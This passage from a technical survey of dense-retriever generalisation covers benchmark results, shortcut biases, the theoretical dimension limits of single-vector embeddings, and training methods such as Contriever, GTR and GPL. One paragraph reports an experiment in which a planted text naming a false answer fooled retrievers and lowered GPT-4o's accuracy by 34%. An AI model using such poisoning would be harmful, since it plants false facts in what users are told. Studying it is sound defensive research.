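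The repair also didn't carry over well to other questions. Training on birthplaces alone raised the average over all 24 relations from 49.7 to 56.2, still far below BM25's 72.0, and lowered accuracy on Natural Questions from 80.1 to 62.8. Adding Natural Questions examples to the training data kept accuracy on that dataset at 70.8, but the average over the 24 relations fell to 47.4, below the 49.7 without extra training. When headquarters or creator questions replaced the birthplace questions in this mixture, the average was 49.5 or 44.1, respectively.

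More varied training data can help. Sciavolino and colleagues trained a DPR from scratch on about 70,000 machine-generated questions, each about a different Wikipedia passage. It averaged 59.3 on EntityQuestions, while a DPR trained the same way on Natural Questions averaged 45.1. Because the two training sets are similar in size, the variety of the questions or the way they were generated explains the gain better than quantity does. Adding a separate question encoder for each relation raised the average to 68.4, still below BM25.

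### Relevance as the training pairs define it

The contrastive loss depends only on how a positive's score compares with those of its negatives, so an encoder learns little from easy negatives. Suppose a question has 127 in-batch negatives that each score 10 below the positive. The positive's softmax probability is $1/(1 + 127e^{-10}) \approx 0.994$, and the loss is about 0.006. A loss this small barely changes the encoder, whether it separated the passages by the exact name or by the general topic.

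Training can also weaken abilities that the loss does not reward. In *Fact Or Facsimile?*, Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025) compared 12 embedding models with the language models they were built from. Every embedding model scored 12 to 43 percentage points lower than its original on a benchmark of factual accuracy.

If the training pairs define relevance, changing them should change how a retriever performs on other datasets. Ren, Qu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A Thorough Examination on Zero-shot Dense Retrieval* with RocketQAv2, a strong dense retriever of the time. They trained it on different combinations of questions and passages and tested each version on six BEIR datasets (SciDocs, SciFact, FiQA, BioASQ, Quora and ArguAna). They measured performance by MRR@10. Each query scores one divided by the rank of the first relevant text, or 0 if there is none in the first ten, and MRR@10 is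 the average over queries. The table shows MRR@10 multiplied by 100.

| Training questions | Training passages | Average MRR@10 on six datasets |
|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | MS MARCO | 37.4 |
| Natural Questions | MS MARCO | 29.2 |
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 33.1 |
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia and MS MARCO | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | Wikipedia | 31.2 |
| SearchQA | Wikipedia | 31.4 |
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia | 23.3 |

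Replacing MS MARCO's questions with those from Natural Questions lowered the score by eight points, while changing the passages used with the Natural Questions set changed it by about four. These comparisons don't fully isolate the effects of questions and passages. To pair questions with a new collection, Ren and colleagues counted passages as relevant if they contained the short answer, but a passage can contain "1969" without answering the question. Such labeling errors could explain why adding MS MARCO passages to Wikipedia lowered the score.

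Neither those labels nor MS MARCO's larger size fully explains its advantage. In another experiment, each question set kept its own passages and the researchers cut MS MARCO to 50,000 questions, about the size of Natural Questions. MS MARCO still led, 37.2 to 29.2. Adding more questions of the same kind also soon stops helping much on other datasets. Going from 50,000 to 500,000 MS MARCO questions added only 2.4 points. With Natural Questions, going from 5,000 to 25,000 questions added nine points, but going from 25,000 to 50,000 added less than one.

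Ren and colleagues also varied the number of passages from which they drew negatives, keeping the training questions and positives the same. They used the second version of MS MARCO, which has 138 million passages. Drawing negatives from the full collection instead of a 1% sample raised the in-domain score from 16.4 to 20.6 but lowered the average on the six other datasets from 39.1 to 38.1. They suspect that the model had learned more of the peculiarities of its training collection. The one-point loss is only weak evidence of harm, but the in-domain gain clearly did not transfer to the other datasets.

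The proposed explanations for why MS MARCO is the better training set rest on correlation. One is vocabulary overlap. A retriever usually did better on a test set when its training queries shared more words with the test queries, and the same held for documents. Another is the variety of question types, measured by entropy, which is higher when types such as "what", "who" and "how" are more evenly mixed. MS MARCO has the highest entropy of the training sets, at 1.66.

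The scores in the table don't fit the second explanation well. Natural Questions has almost the same entropy as MS MARCO, 1.65, but produced a much weaker retriever. SearchQA consists almost entirely of statements, with an entropy of 0.06, yet it did as well as TriviaQA and far better than HotpotQA, whose entropy is 1.41. There is better support for the narrower claim that having training and test queries of the same form helps. SearchQA was among the better Wikipedia-based training sets for SciFact and ArguAna, where the queries are also statements.

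### Unfamiliar questions on a familiar collection

All these tests change both the collection and the questions. *Evaluating Interpolation and Extrapolation Performance of Neural Retrieval Models* (Zhan, Xie et al., 2022) keeps the collection fixed and varies only how closely the training questions resemble the test questions. The paper calls it *interpolation* when at least one training question is similar to the test question, and *extrapolation* when none is.

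High scores on the usual MS MARCO tests partly reflect interpolation, meaning that the test questions are very similar to ones the retriever was trained on. Two small, thoroughly judged test sets, from the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks of the evaluation conference TREC, use MS MARCO passages and have 97 questions in total. Annotators compared each test question with up to 20 of the nearest training questions. In both years, 93% of the test questions shared at least one entity with a training question. In 2019, 51% had a training question with exactly the same intent, and in 2020, 37% did. For example, one test question was "do google docs auto save", and the training set contains "do google docs automatically save".

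Zhan and colleagues then built pairs of training sets of equal size. In each pair, one set held the training questions nearest to the test questions, as judged by an embedding model, and the other left those out. The test questions and passages stayed the same, so any drop in performance comes from the change in training questions. The table gives nDCG@10, multiplied by 100, for models trained on 45,000 questions.

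| System | Family | Trained on similar questions | Trained on dissimilar questions | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT reranker | reranking | 69.2 | 68.0 | −2% |
| ColBERT | late interaction | 64.9 | 63.3 | −2% |
| Dense retriever | dense | 64.7 | 55.8 | −14% |
| SPLADE | learned sparse | 61.5 | 51.2 | −17% |

The dense retriever matched ColBERT on familiar questions but trailed it by 7.5 points on unfamiliar ones. BM25 scored about 49 on both. So a dense retriever loses accuracy on unfamiliar questions even when it searches the passages it was trained for, though it still beat BM25 on this test.

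The designs may differ less than the table suggests. SPLADE's loss shrank to 5% with 200,000 training questions, while the dense retriever's was still 11%. In a second experiment, Zhan and colleagues sorted MS MARCO's questions into five clusters, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The loss in MRR@10 was 12% for the dense retriever, 13% for SPLADE, 9% for ColBERT and 6% for the reranker. The questions were grouped by similarity using an embedding model, so the split may be harder for dense retrievers than for other designs.

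A dense retriever's ability to handle unfamiliar questions seems to come largely from pretraining. When the training questions were dissimilar to the test questions instead of similar, recall@100 fell by 30% for an encoder that started from random weights, compared with 8% for one that started from BERT's. Training with hard negatives raised nDCG@10 for both similar and dissimilar questions, but the relative loss between them only shrank from 14% to 12%.

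Zhan and colleagues also tested whether retrievers that do well on unfamiliar Bing questions do well on other datasets. They trained 48 dense retrievers, half on questions similar to the Bing test questions and half on dissimilar ones, and ran them all on 14 BEIR datasets. For the retrievers trained on dissimilar questions, the ranking by Bing score closely matched the ranking on TREC-COVID (a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement) and on Natural Questions (0.94). For those trained on similar questions, the correlations were 0.54 and 0.79.

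The pattern did not hold on datasets that define relevance differently. The correlation was −0.41 on Touché-2020, −0.35 on Climate-FEVER and −0.18 on FEVER, so the retrievers that were better at unfamiliar Bing questions tended to be somewhat worse at finding arguments, or evidence for a claim. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the different definitions of relevance explain this. That is plausible for these datasets, but it doesn't explain why the correlation was only 0.28 on FiQA, which consists of ordinary questions about finance.

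### Shortcuts

A rule much cruder than "this passage answers the question" can still pick out the right passage in most training examples. In a collection of short passages like MS MARCO, a short text that names the right thing near its beginning is often correct. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested six dense retrievers for such rules.

They began by inspecting 60 retrieval errors. In 33 of them the problem was a long document, in 19 the retriever had disregarded the missing answer, and in 11 it had failed to match two forms of a name, such as "Esteban Gomez" and "Estevao Gomes". (Some errors had more than one problem.)

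Fayyaz and colleagues needed to know exactly which sentence contains which fact for their controlled tests, so they used Re-DocRED, a set of Wikipedia texts in which annotators have marked facts as triples, such as (Albert Einstein, educated at, University of Zurich). A template turns the name and the relation into a question, and the third element is the answer. They kept only questions for which a single sentence, the evidence sentence, contains both the name and the answer. For each of 250 such questions per test, they built two texts that differ in one respect.

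| Property | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Length | evidence sentence alone | evidence sentence plus the rest of the document |
| Position | evidence sentence at the start | evidence sentence at the end |
| Form of the name | same short form as in the question | longer form of the name |
| Repetition | evidence sentence plus two sentences that repeat the name | evidence sentence plus two that do not |
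| Answer | evidence sentence, then neutral sentences | a sentence with the name but no answer, then the same neutral sentences |

In the first four tests, both texts in each pair contained the answer, and the retrievers consistently scored the first text higher. Length, position and the form of the name had stronger effects than repetition. The texts in a pair differed only in the feature being tested, so that feature caused the difference in score.

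The paper reports the score differences as paired *t*-statistics, each the average difference divided by its standard error. With 250 pairs, a value beyond about 1.97 is unlikely to be chance. When the form of the name varied, the statistic was 16.6 for DRAGON+ and 14.3 for the version of Contriever trained on MS MARCO. Dividing these values by the square root of 250 gives effect sizes of roughly one, meaning that using the name's long form lowered the score by about one standard deviation of the differences.

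Dense retrievers favour exact matches, yet they do badly on rare names. A matching name raises a passage's score, but for an obscure name, training has not made the increase large enough to outweigh everything else in the passage.

The fifth test measured whether retrievers score text higher when it contains the answer. Those trained on labelled pairs did, especially the two DRAGON models. The original Contriever, trained only on unlabelled text, scored text without the answer slightly higher. Training on MS MARCO's labels therefore seems to help retrievers favour text that contains the answer. The labels are also not the source of every shortcut, because the original Contriever had almost the same sensitivity to the form of a name (13.3) as the version trained on MS MARCO.

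The sensitivity to position is easier to trace to training. João Coelho and colleagues (2024), cited by Fayyaz and colleagues, followed retrievers through successive stages of training and found that the bias towards early text appeared in contrastive pretraining and grew with training on MS MARCO. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the sensitivity to length comes from the encoder's design, because unrelated sentences dilute the evidence when the whole text has to fit into one vector. Their experiments do not separate this effect from that of training on short passages.

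Preferring one of two good texts becomes a mistake when the preference outweighs the presence of the answer. To test this, Fayyaz and colleagues combined the shortcuts in a *foil*, a text without the answer. For "Who is the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity?", the foil gives the game's title twice and then a sentence saying that "Assassin's Creed Unity" received mixed reviews. The competing text has a sentence naming the publisher, Ubisoft, between two copies of four unrelated sentences, here about a town in Nigeria. The table shows how often each retriever scored the text with the answer higher. Guessing would give 50%.

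| Retriever | Family | Answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | dense | 0.4% |
| RetroMAE (MS MARCO) | dense | 0.4% |
| Contriever (MS MARCO) | dense | 0.8% |
| DRAGON-RoBERTa | dense | 0.8% |
| DRAGON+ | dense | 1.2% |
| COCO-DR (MS MARCO) | dense | 2.4% |
| ColBERTv2 | late interaction | 7.6% |
| ReasonIR-8B | LLM-based | 8.0% |

A larger model and different training data did not remove the problem in ReasonIR-8B, which has eight billion parameters and was built for questions that require reasoning. ColBERTv2 keeps a vector for every token and failed nearly as often, so compressing a text into one vector can't be the only cause.

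These percentages are a poor guide to how often retrievers fail in normal use. In an ordinary search through 105,925 texts from the same source, DRAGON+ reached a recall@10 of 0.63. Few real documents surround their one useful sentence with eight sentences on another subject, although careless chunking can produce similar passages.

BM25 would probably fail the foil test as well. Suppose the foil contains the title three times in 20 words, the text with the answer contains it once in 180 words, and the average text is 100 words long. With $k_1 = 1.2$ and $b = 0.75$, BM25 multiplies the weight of each word in the title by 0.86 for the foil and by 0.34 for the text with the answer. The test therefore shows that retrievers of this kind can score a text highly whether or not it contains the answer, but not that dense retrievers are worse than word matching in this respect. It can't by itself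 explain why they lose to BM25 on unfamiliar data.

The effect depends partly on how the query is worded. In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues tested five ways of rewriting or expanding queries on six retrievers, looking at the same four shortcuts. Simply having a language model rewrite the query worked best, reducing the biases by 54% in aggregate, though it did not work under all conditions.

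Fayyaz and colleagues also measured how such mistakes affect the generator. They gave GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, one text at a time and asked for the answer. With the text containing the evidence, GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o-mini 88.0%. With the foil, the models were slightly less accurate than with no text, because they sometimes replied that the document did not contain the information.

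Adding a false answer to the foil did more damage. The researchers inserted a sentence that resembled the evidence but named a wrong entity, such as Electronic Arts as the publisher of *Assassin's Creed Unity*. Five of the six dense retrievers scored this poisoned text above the true one every time, and the sixth in 98.8% of cases. Accuracy with the poisoned text was 34% lower than with no text. The generators received only this text, whereas a RAG system usually passes on several passages, and a correct passage among them might have limited the harm.

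## Does part of the failure come from using one vector per text?

Training on more varied data can in principle repair a failure caused by unfamiliar data, but it wouldn't help if a single fixed-length vector could not represent which texts are relevant to which queries. The comparisons so far leave both explanations open. ColBERT, which keeps a vector for every token, lost less accuracy on unfamiliar questions than a dense retriever did, but it made almost as many shortcut errors. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) argued for such a capacity limit in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, and several groups replied in 2026.

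### From relevance labels to a minimum dimension

Weller and colleagues write the relevance labels as a matrix $A$ with one row per query and one column per text. The entry $A_{ij}$ is 1 if text $j$ is relevant to query $i$, and 0 otherwise. If a dense retriever's vectors have $d$ numbers each, its dot-product scores for all the pairs form a second matrix,

$$B = U^{\top}V$$

where the columns of $U$ are the query vectors and the columns of $V$ are the text vectors. The *rank* of a matrix is the smallest number of rows from which one can build all its rows by scaling and adding. Since $B$ comes from vectors with only $d$ numbers each, its rank is at most $d$.

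The retriever ranks perfectly if the relevant texts in every row of $B$ have higher scores than the others. The exact scores don't matter, so the rank of $B$ can be lower than the rank of $A$. To find out how low, replace every 0 in $A$ with −1, which gives the matrix $2A-\mathbf{1}$. Its *sign rank* is the lowest rank of any matrix whose entries have the same signs. Weller and colleagues prove that the smallest sufficient dimension is either the sign rank or one less:

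$$\text{rank}_{\pm}(2A-\mathbf{1}) - 1 \;\le\; d_{\min} \;\le\; \text{rank}_{\pm}(2A-\mathbf{1})$$

Take three queries and three texts, with each text relevant to one query:

$$2A-\mathbf{1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & -1\\ -1 & 1 & -1\\ -1 & -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix on the left has rank 3. $B$ has the same signs but only rank 2, because its third row is minus the sum of the first two. Rank 1 is impossible, since all rows would then be multiples of a single row and their signs would be identical or opposite. The sign rank is therefore 2, and the retriever needs one or two dimensions. One is too few because, if each text is a single number, a positive query ranks the largest number first and a negative query ranks the smallest first, so the text in the middle never ranks first. Two dimensions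 are enough, with the three vectors pointing 120 degrees apart.

The sign rank of a matrix can be arbitrarily high, so for every dimension there are patterns of relevance that no retriever with that dimension can reproduce. For example, with two dimensions and vectors of equal length, all the texts lie on a circle, and the top two for any query are neighbours. Six texts form 15 pairs, but only the six pairs of neighbours can be the top two.

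### Few relevant texts need few dimensions

The sign-rank bound turns out to be weak when each query has only a few relevant texts. Weller and colleagues acknowledge in a later version of the paper that the sign rank for all combinations of $k$ texts depends only on $k$, and not on the size of the collection. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (the lead author publishes as Archish S), show how five dimensions can serve every possible pair. Number the texts 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give text $j$ the vector $(1, j, j^2, j^3, j^4)$. If the query vector holds the coefficients of a polynomial, its dot product with text $j$ is the value of that polynomial at $j$. When texts 3 and 7 are relevant, a suitable polynomial is

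$$-(x-2.5)(x-3.5)(x-6.5)(x-7.5)$$

It is about 3.9 at 3 and at 7, and negative at every other whole number. In general, $2k+1$ dimensions are enough for $k$ relevant texts. The title of Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), *ℝ^{2k} is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, gives a lower figure of $2k$.

No real system could use these vectors. For the 50,000th text the last number is about $6 \times 10^{18}$, and the terms of the dot product have to cancel almost perfectly to leave the right sign. A more useful calculation requires a *margin* $m$: with all vectors of length 1, relevant texts must score at least $m$ and all others at most $-m$. For that case Weller and colleagues prove

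$$d \;\ge\; \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/m)}$$

where $n$ is the number of texts. For all pairs among 50,000 texts and a margin of 0.1, at least nine dimensions are necessary. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, settled how many are sufficient. The widest achievable margin takes a dimension proportional to $k \log(n/k)$, and no more.

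$k\log(n/k)$ is about 20 for two relevant texts among 50,000, and about 1,150 for 100 among 10 million. These are only rough guides because the proof doesn't specify the constant factor. Embedding models typically have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, which is probably plenty when a query has a handful of relevant texts, but may not be enough when it has hundreds and every combination has to be retrievable.

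### Optimising the vectors directly

Weller and colleagues also looked for the limit experimentally, without a language model. They began with random vectors for $n$ texts and for one query per pair of texts, then adjusted these vectors directly to minimise the contrastive loss on those same queries. They regarded this as the best case for any embedding model, because a real encoder must compute its vectors from words. They added texts one at a time until the optimisation could no longer get every query right.

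With 4 dimensions, it failed at 10 texts. With 10 dimensions it failed at 36, with 20 at 120, and with 45, the largest dimension tested, at 626. A cubic curve fits these points closely. Extrapolating it puts failure at about 500,000 texts for 512 dimensions, 4 million for 1,024 and 250 million for 4,096. Weller and colleagues concluded that even the largest embeddings can't cover all the pairs in a web-scale collection.

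But five dimensions are enough for all pairs in theory, so the optimisation was failing to find vectors that exist. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with the sigmoid loss, which treats each query-text pair as a separate yes-or-no decision. With this loss, the optimisation needed close to five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of texts, and produced wider margins. So the cubic curve reflects the contrastive loss more than a limit of vectors themselves. It could still matter in practice, because developers train nearly all text retrievers with a contrastive loss.

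### The LIMIT dataset

To test real models, Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a dataset of 50,000 texts about invented people. Each text lists just under 50 things that one person likes, in the form "Jon Durben likes Quokkas and Apples". The dataset also has 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes Quokkas?", each with exactly two right answers. All the answers come from the same 46 people, who form 1,035 possible pairs, and nearly every pair is the answer to some question. A small version of the dataset contains only the texts about those 46 people.

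The table gives recall as a percentage, with each dense model at its full dimension.

| Retriever | Family | Full, recall@2 | Full, recall@100 | Small, recall@2 | Small, recall@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | word matching | 85.7 | 93.6 | 97.8 | 100.0 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | late interaction | 23.1 | 54.8 | 83.5 | 99.1 |
| Promptriever | LLM-based | 3.0 | 18.9 | 54.3 | 97.7 |
| GritLM | LLM-based | 2.4 | 12.9 | 38.4 | 90.5 |
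| Gemini Embedding | LLM-based | 1.6 | 10.0 | 33.7 | 87.9 |
| E5-Mistral | LLM-based | 1.3 | 8.3 | 29.5 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3 Embedding | LLM-based | 0.8 | 4.8 | 19.0 | 73.8 |
| Snowflake Arctic L | dense | 0.4 | 3.3 | 19.4 | 76.0 |

These scores are very low for such easy questions. Picking 20 of the 46 people at random would give a recall@20 of 43% on the small version. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a generative model, answered all 1,000 questions correctly when it had the 46 texts in its prompt. LIMIT suits BM25 unusually well, since the word in the question appears only in the two correct texts.

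Weller and colleagues offer two observations in favour of a capacity limit. First, scores fall when they shorten the vectors. Promptriever's recall@100 drops from 18.9% with 4,096 dimensions to 0.1% with 32, although some of these models had no training for shortened vectors. Second, scores depend on the pattern of answers. When Weller and colleagues rebuilt LIMIT so that each question had its own two people, or so that the pairs were a random sample from a larger group, every model did much better. GritLM's recall@100 was about 50 points higher.

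The second observation is harder to explain away, because the rebuilt versions use the same kinds of text and question. But they differ in more than the number of combinations. An off-the-shelf model encodes each text separately, so a new pattern can only affect its scores by changing what the texts contain. In the original LIMIT, each of the 46 people has about 43 of the items that the questions mention. When every question has its own two people, each of those 2,000 people has only one such item.

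### What fine-tuning changed

Weller and colleagues concluded that the LIMIT task is hard in itself and that domain shift doesn't explain the low scores, even though LIMIT's long lists of unrelated items look like nothing in MS MARCO. They reasoned that if domain shift were the cause, training on similar examples should raise the scores a lot. They fine-tuned a dense retriever, modernbert-embed-large, on 2,000 LIMIT-style examples about items that don't occur in the test, and its recall@10 rose from near zero to 2.8% at best. When they trained it on the test questions themselves, recall@10 reached 99.8%.

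The result of training on the test questions is hard to reconcile with a limit on dimension. That model had a recall@2 of 96.5% with 1,024 dimensions and 85.5% with 32, so even very short vectors can represent most of LIMIT's combinations. Weller and colleagues find it notable that the model didn't solve the task completely with 64 dimensions, although freely optimised vectors handle 46 texts with 12. The model failed to generalise from some items to others. This failure is compatible with domain shift, which training on 2,000 examples won't necessarily fix.

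S and colleagues blame domain shift and report much larger gains from fine-tuning Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a dense retriever with 1,024 dimensions, on several variants of LIMIT. The second row of the table is a calculation for comparison.

| Training | Recall@2 | Recall@10 | Recall@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| *Random choice among the 46 people* | 4.3 | 21.7 | 100 |
| 800 of the test questions, tested on the other 200 | 4.8 | 18.0 | 100 |
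| 848 questions about other items, same texts | 12.5 | 39.7 | 100 |
| The test questions, with newly generated texts | 18.8 | 38.9 | 73.9 |

The rise in recall@10 from about 1% to 40% is the main evidence for their view, but much of that rise may come from a shortcut. A recall@50 of 100% suggests that the model learned which 46 of the 50,000 texts are ever correct answers. The model trained on 800 of the questions does no better than choosing among those 46 at random.

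Training on newly generated texts is a cleaner test, because the model couldn't memorise which people were the right answers. Recall@2 still rose from 0.8% to 18.8%, so the model learned something about matching items to lists. However, it had seen all the test items in training. When a model was trained on LIMIT and tested on a version with different items, its recall@100 fell from 7.1% to zero. Together with the 2.8% that Weller and colleagues found, this suggests that dense retrievers can learn particular items but transfer very little to new ones.

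After the same fine-tuning, the late-interaction model GTE-ModernColBERT scored 100% on LIMIT and 99.9% on the version with different items. It also kept its earlier abilities, with recall@100 on MS MARCO falling only from 83.0% to 82.0%, while the dense model's fell from 63.1% to 38.1%. One reason is that a late-interaction retriever compares the word "quokkas" in the question directly with "quokkas" in the text, whereas a dense retriever has to recover the word from a vector that also represents about 47 other things.

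S and colleagues use a simple model to estimate how hard that recovery is. The model gives every item a random vector and represents a text as the sum of its items' vectors, scaled to length 1. For a question about one item, a relevant text scores on average $\sqrt{d/\ell}$ standard deviations above the irrelevant ones, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\ell$ is the number of items in the text. With 4,096 dimensions and 48 items, this is 9.2 standard deviations, easily enough to rank the relevant text above 50,000 irrelevant ones. The real models with 4,096 dimensions do far worse, so the number of dimensions can't be what limits their performance on LIMIT.

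The formula implies that longer texts and larger collections are harder for dense retrievers, because longer texts reduce the relevant text's score lead and larger collections contain more texts that could outscore it. Text length matters much less for late interaction. In a small check on real data, S and colleagues added a million MS MARCO passages to SciFact's 5,183 abstracts, and the dense retriever's recall@10 fell by roughly 20%.

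### Do real collections come near the limit?

In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) measured capacity on existing datasets. They encoded the texts with an ordinary embedding model and kept those vectors fixed. For each query, they used the labels to search for the best possible query vector. The recall of the vector they found is a lower bound on the recall that the fixed text vectors allow. They measured recall over as many results as the query has relevant texts, so three results for a query with three relevant texts.

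The table shows their figures for Qwen3-Embedding-4B, in percent. Fine-tuned models were tested on held-out queries. BRIGHT is a benchmark of 12 datasets where finding the relevant text takes some reasoning.

| Dataset | Best query vector | Model as released | Model after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMIT | 100 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| BRIGHT (average) | 98.1 | 9.8 | 24.5 |
| SciFact | 100 | 63.2 | 76.6 |
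| FiQA | 99.5 | 45.5 | 36.3 |
| SCIDOCS | 97.6 | 19.4 | 19.2 |
| Touché-2020 | 93.8 | 23.3 | 20.3 |
| TREC-COVID | 73.7 | 48.0 | 47.0 |

On most datasets, the text vectors would allow almost perfect retrieval, but the model's query vectors fall far short of it. Even DistilBERT, a small encoder with 768 dimensions, produced text vectors that allow a score of 100% on LIMIT. The exception is TREC-COVID, whose queries have nearly 500 relevant texts on average. The theory predicts that dimension could start to matter at that point.

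The best query vector is a generous standard because Wikum and colleagues found it using the answers. It shows that a good vector exists, but not that any encoder could compute it from the query's text. They also construct an artificial task in which a small network could produce perfect query vectors, but a broad class of training methods would need exponentially many steps to find that network. They note that real tasks may not resemble this one and that part of the gap reflects their own fine-tuning. They trained their BRIGHT models on only 53 to 135 queries per dataset.

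Existing test sets also require far fewer combinations of relevant texts than LIMIT. Weller and colleagues measured how much queries share relevant texts by adding up each query's overlap with all the others in its dataset. The average per query was 28.5 for LIMIT, 0.4 for SciFact and 0 for Natural Questions. Scores on LIMIT don't track scores on BEIR either. Of the six dense models, Qwen3 Embedding had the best BEIR average and the second-worst LIMIT score. Limited capacity therefore probably doesn't explain most of the losses on BEIR.

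Weller and colleagues reply that test sets contain only a tiny sample of what people could ask. QUEST, a dataset with queries such as "Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels", has 3,357 queries and 325,000 texts. Those texts can form about $10^{92}$ different sets of 20, and users can combine categories in ways that nobody has tested. More queries of this kind would require more combinations of texts, but people would only ever ask for a minute fraction of those sets.

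The theoretical support for a limit is stronger when queries have many relevant texts. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Garg and Shiragur, 2026) describes a family of retrieval tasks for which single vectors would have to be exponentially large, while sets of vectors of moderate size are enough. Since $2k+1$ dimensions always suffice for $k$ relevant texts, these tasks must include queries with very many relevant texts. On ANDOR, a benchmark Garg and Shiragur built from this construction, leading single-vector models did poorly and improved only marginally with fine-tuning, whereas multi-vector models started higher and improved substantially.

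## How far can better training close the gap?

If vector size explains little of the loss on BEIR, better training should recover much of that loss without changing the retriever's design. Labelled pairs for a new subject or task are expensive, so since 2021 researchers have mostly looked for training signals that need few or no human labels.

### Pretraining on unlabelled text

BERT was trained to fill in missing words, so it starts retrieval training with little prior training in comparing texts. In *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning*, Izacard, Caron and colleagues (2021) trained it to compare texts and called the result Contriever. They cut two random spans from the same document, each 5% to 50% of its length, deleted about a tenth of the tokens, and treated one span as a question and the other as its positive. They used spans from other documents as negatives.

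Contriever's training keeps the vectors of 131,072 earlier spans in a queue as extra negatives. A second copy of the encoder computes these vectors, and its parameters $\theta_k$ follow those of the main encoder, $\theta_q$, very slowly:

$$\theta_k \leftarrow 0.9995\,\theta_k + 0.0005\,\theta_q$$

Vectors from earlier batches therefore stay comparable with new ones.

Two spans chosen at random from one document often overlap, which trains the encoder to match exact words, as BM25 does. An older method used one span as the query and the rest of the document as its match, so the two usually had no text in common. In a smaller comparison, before training on labeled data, random spans scored 32.2 on BEIR and the older method scored 25.9.

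The full Contriever, trained without labels, averaged 36.0 nDCG@10 on 14 BEIR datasets plus MS MARCO, compared with 41.7 for BM25 and 8.7 for plain BERT. Contriever was more useful as a starting point for supervised training. When Izacard and colleagues trained BERT and Contriever on MS MARCO in the same way, BERT reached 42.0 on BEIR and Contriever 46.5, so Contriever's pretraining added about 4.5 points.

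Pretraining on unlabelled text also helped with languages absent from the labelled training data. A multilingual version of the model was pretrained on unlabelled text in 29 languages and then trained on MS MARCO, which is in English. On Swahili questions about Swahili Wikipedia, its recall@100 was 91.4%, against 76.4% for BM25 and 74.1% for a multilingual BERT with similar MS MARCO training. Further training on labelled questions from the test's own dataset, which covers 11 languages, raised the Swahili figure only to 93.7%, though it improved the ranking of the results a lot.

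### Larger encoders with the same vector size

Ni, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Large Dual Encoders Are Generalizable Retrievers*, tested whether the single vector is the bottleneck. They built four retrievers, named GTR, from the encoder half of Google's language model T5, all with vectors of 768 numbers. They trained each model first on 2 billion question-answer pairs from sites such as Reddit and Stack Overflow, then on MS MARCO. The table gives nDCG@10, multiplied by 100.

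| Retriever | Parameters | MS MARCO | Average of 18 BEIR datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-Base | 110 million | 42.0 | 41.6 |
| GTR-Large | 335 million | 43.0 | 44.5 |
| GTR-XL | 1.24 billion | 43.9 | 45.3 |
| GTR-XXL | 4.8 billion | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| BM25 | – | 22.8 | 42.3 |

The largest model scored 4.2 points higher than the smallest on BEIR and 2.2 points higher on MS MARCO. The larger encoders evidently represented text better in the same 768 dimensions.

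The gains from GTR-Base to GTR-XXL were uneven. The largest was on FiQA, from 34.9 to 46.7, where the answers are forum posts much like those in the pretraining pairs. On BioASQ, the score rose only from 27.1 to 32.4, still 14 points behind BM25, though BioASQ's labels favour word matching. On TREC-COVID, the score fell from 53.9 to 50.1.

More labelled data from MS MARCO did not help GTR-XXL on BEIR either. Its BEIR average was 46.5 with a tenth of the MS MARCO training questions and 45.8 with all of them, though its MS MARCO score fell to 43.0 with the smaller sample. The forum pairs seem to have made the small sample sufficient. Without them, the 1.24-billion-parameter model did better with all of MS MARCO (43.3) than with a tenth of it (41.8).

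### Questions written for the target collection

Contriever and GTR are trained once and then used on every collection. A developer who has the target collection can instead train a retriever on questions that a model writes about the collection's passages, as with GenQ. One weakness is that the contrastive loss treats each generated question's source passage as a good match and every other passage as wrong.

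Wang, Thakur and colleagues (2021), in *GPL*, addressed this by having a reranker grade the pairs. Their method, generative pseudo labeling, has four steps.

1. A T5 model trained on MS MARCO reads passages from the target collection and writes at least three questions for each, about 250,000 in all. For a large collection, it reads only a sample.
2. Two existing dense retrievers each find 50 passages per question, which become the candidate negatives.
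3. A reranker, also trained on MS MARCO, scores the question $Q$ with its source passage $P^+$ and with one negative $P^-$. The difference between the scores is the margin, $\delta = \text{CE}(Q,P^+) - \text{CE}(Q,P^-)$, where CE stands for cross-encoder.
4. The dense retriever trains until the difference between its own two scores, $\hat\delta$, comes close to that margin. Over a batch of $M$ examples, the loss is

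$$L = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(\hat\delta_i - \delta_i\right)^2$$

One generated question for FiQA was "what is futures contract". The reranker scored the question's source passage 10.3. It scored a retrieved passage that only mentions the deposit on one such contract 2.0, so the target margin is 8.3. Another retrieved passage defines the term properly and scored 8.2, for a margin of only 2.1. An ordinary contrastive loss would treat both retrieved passages as wrong, so training would push a good definition away from the question.

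The table gives nDCG@10 (×100) for six specialised BEIR datasets (FiQA, SciFact, BioASQ, TREC-COVID, CQADupStack and Robust04) and also shows three of them separately. Wang and colleagues shortened the BioASQ collection. They also removed the papers without abstracts from TREC-COVID, so the bare titles that TAS-B ranked too high do not affect these scores.

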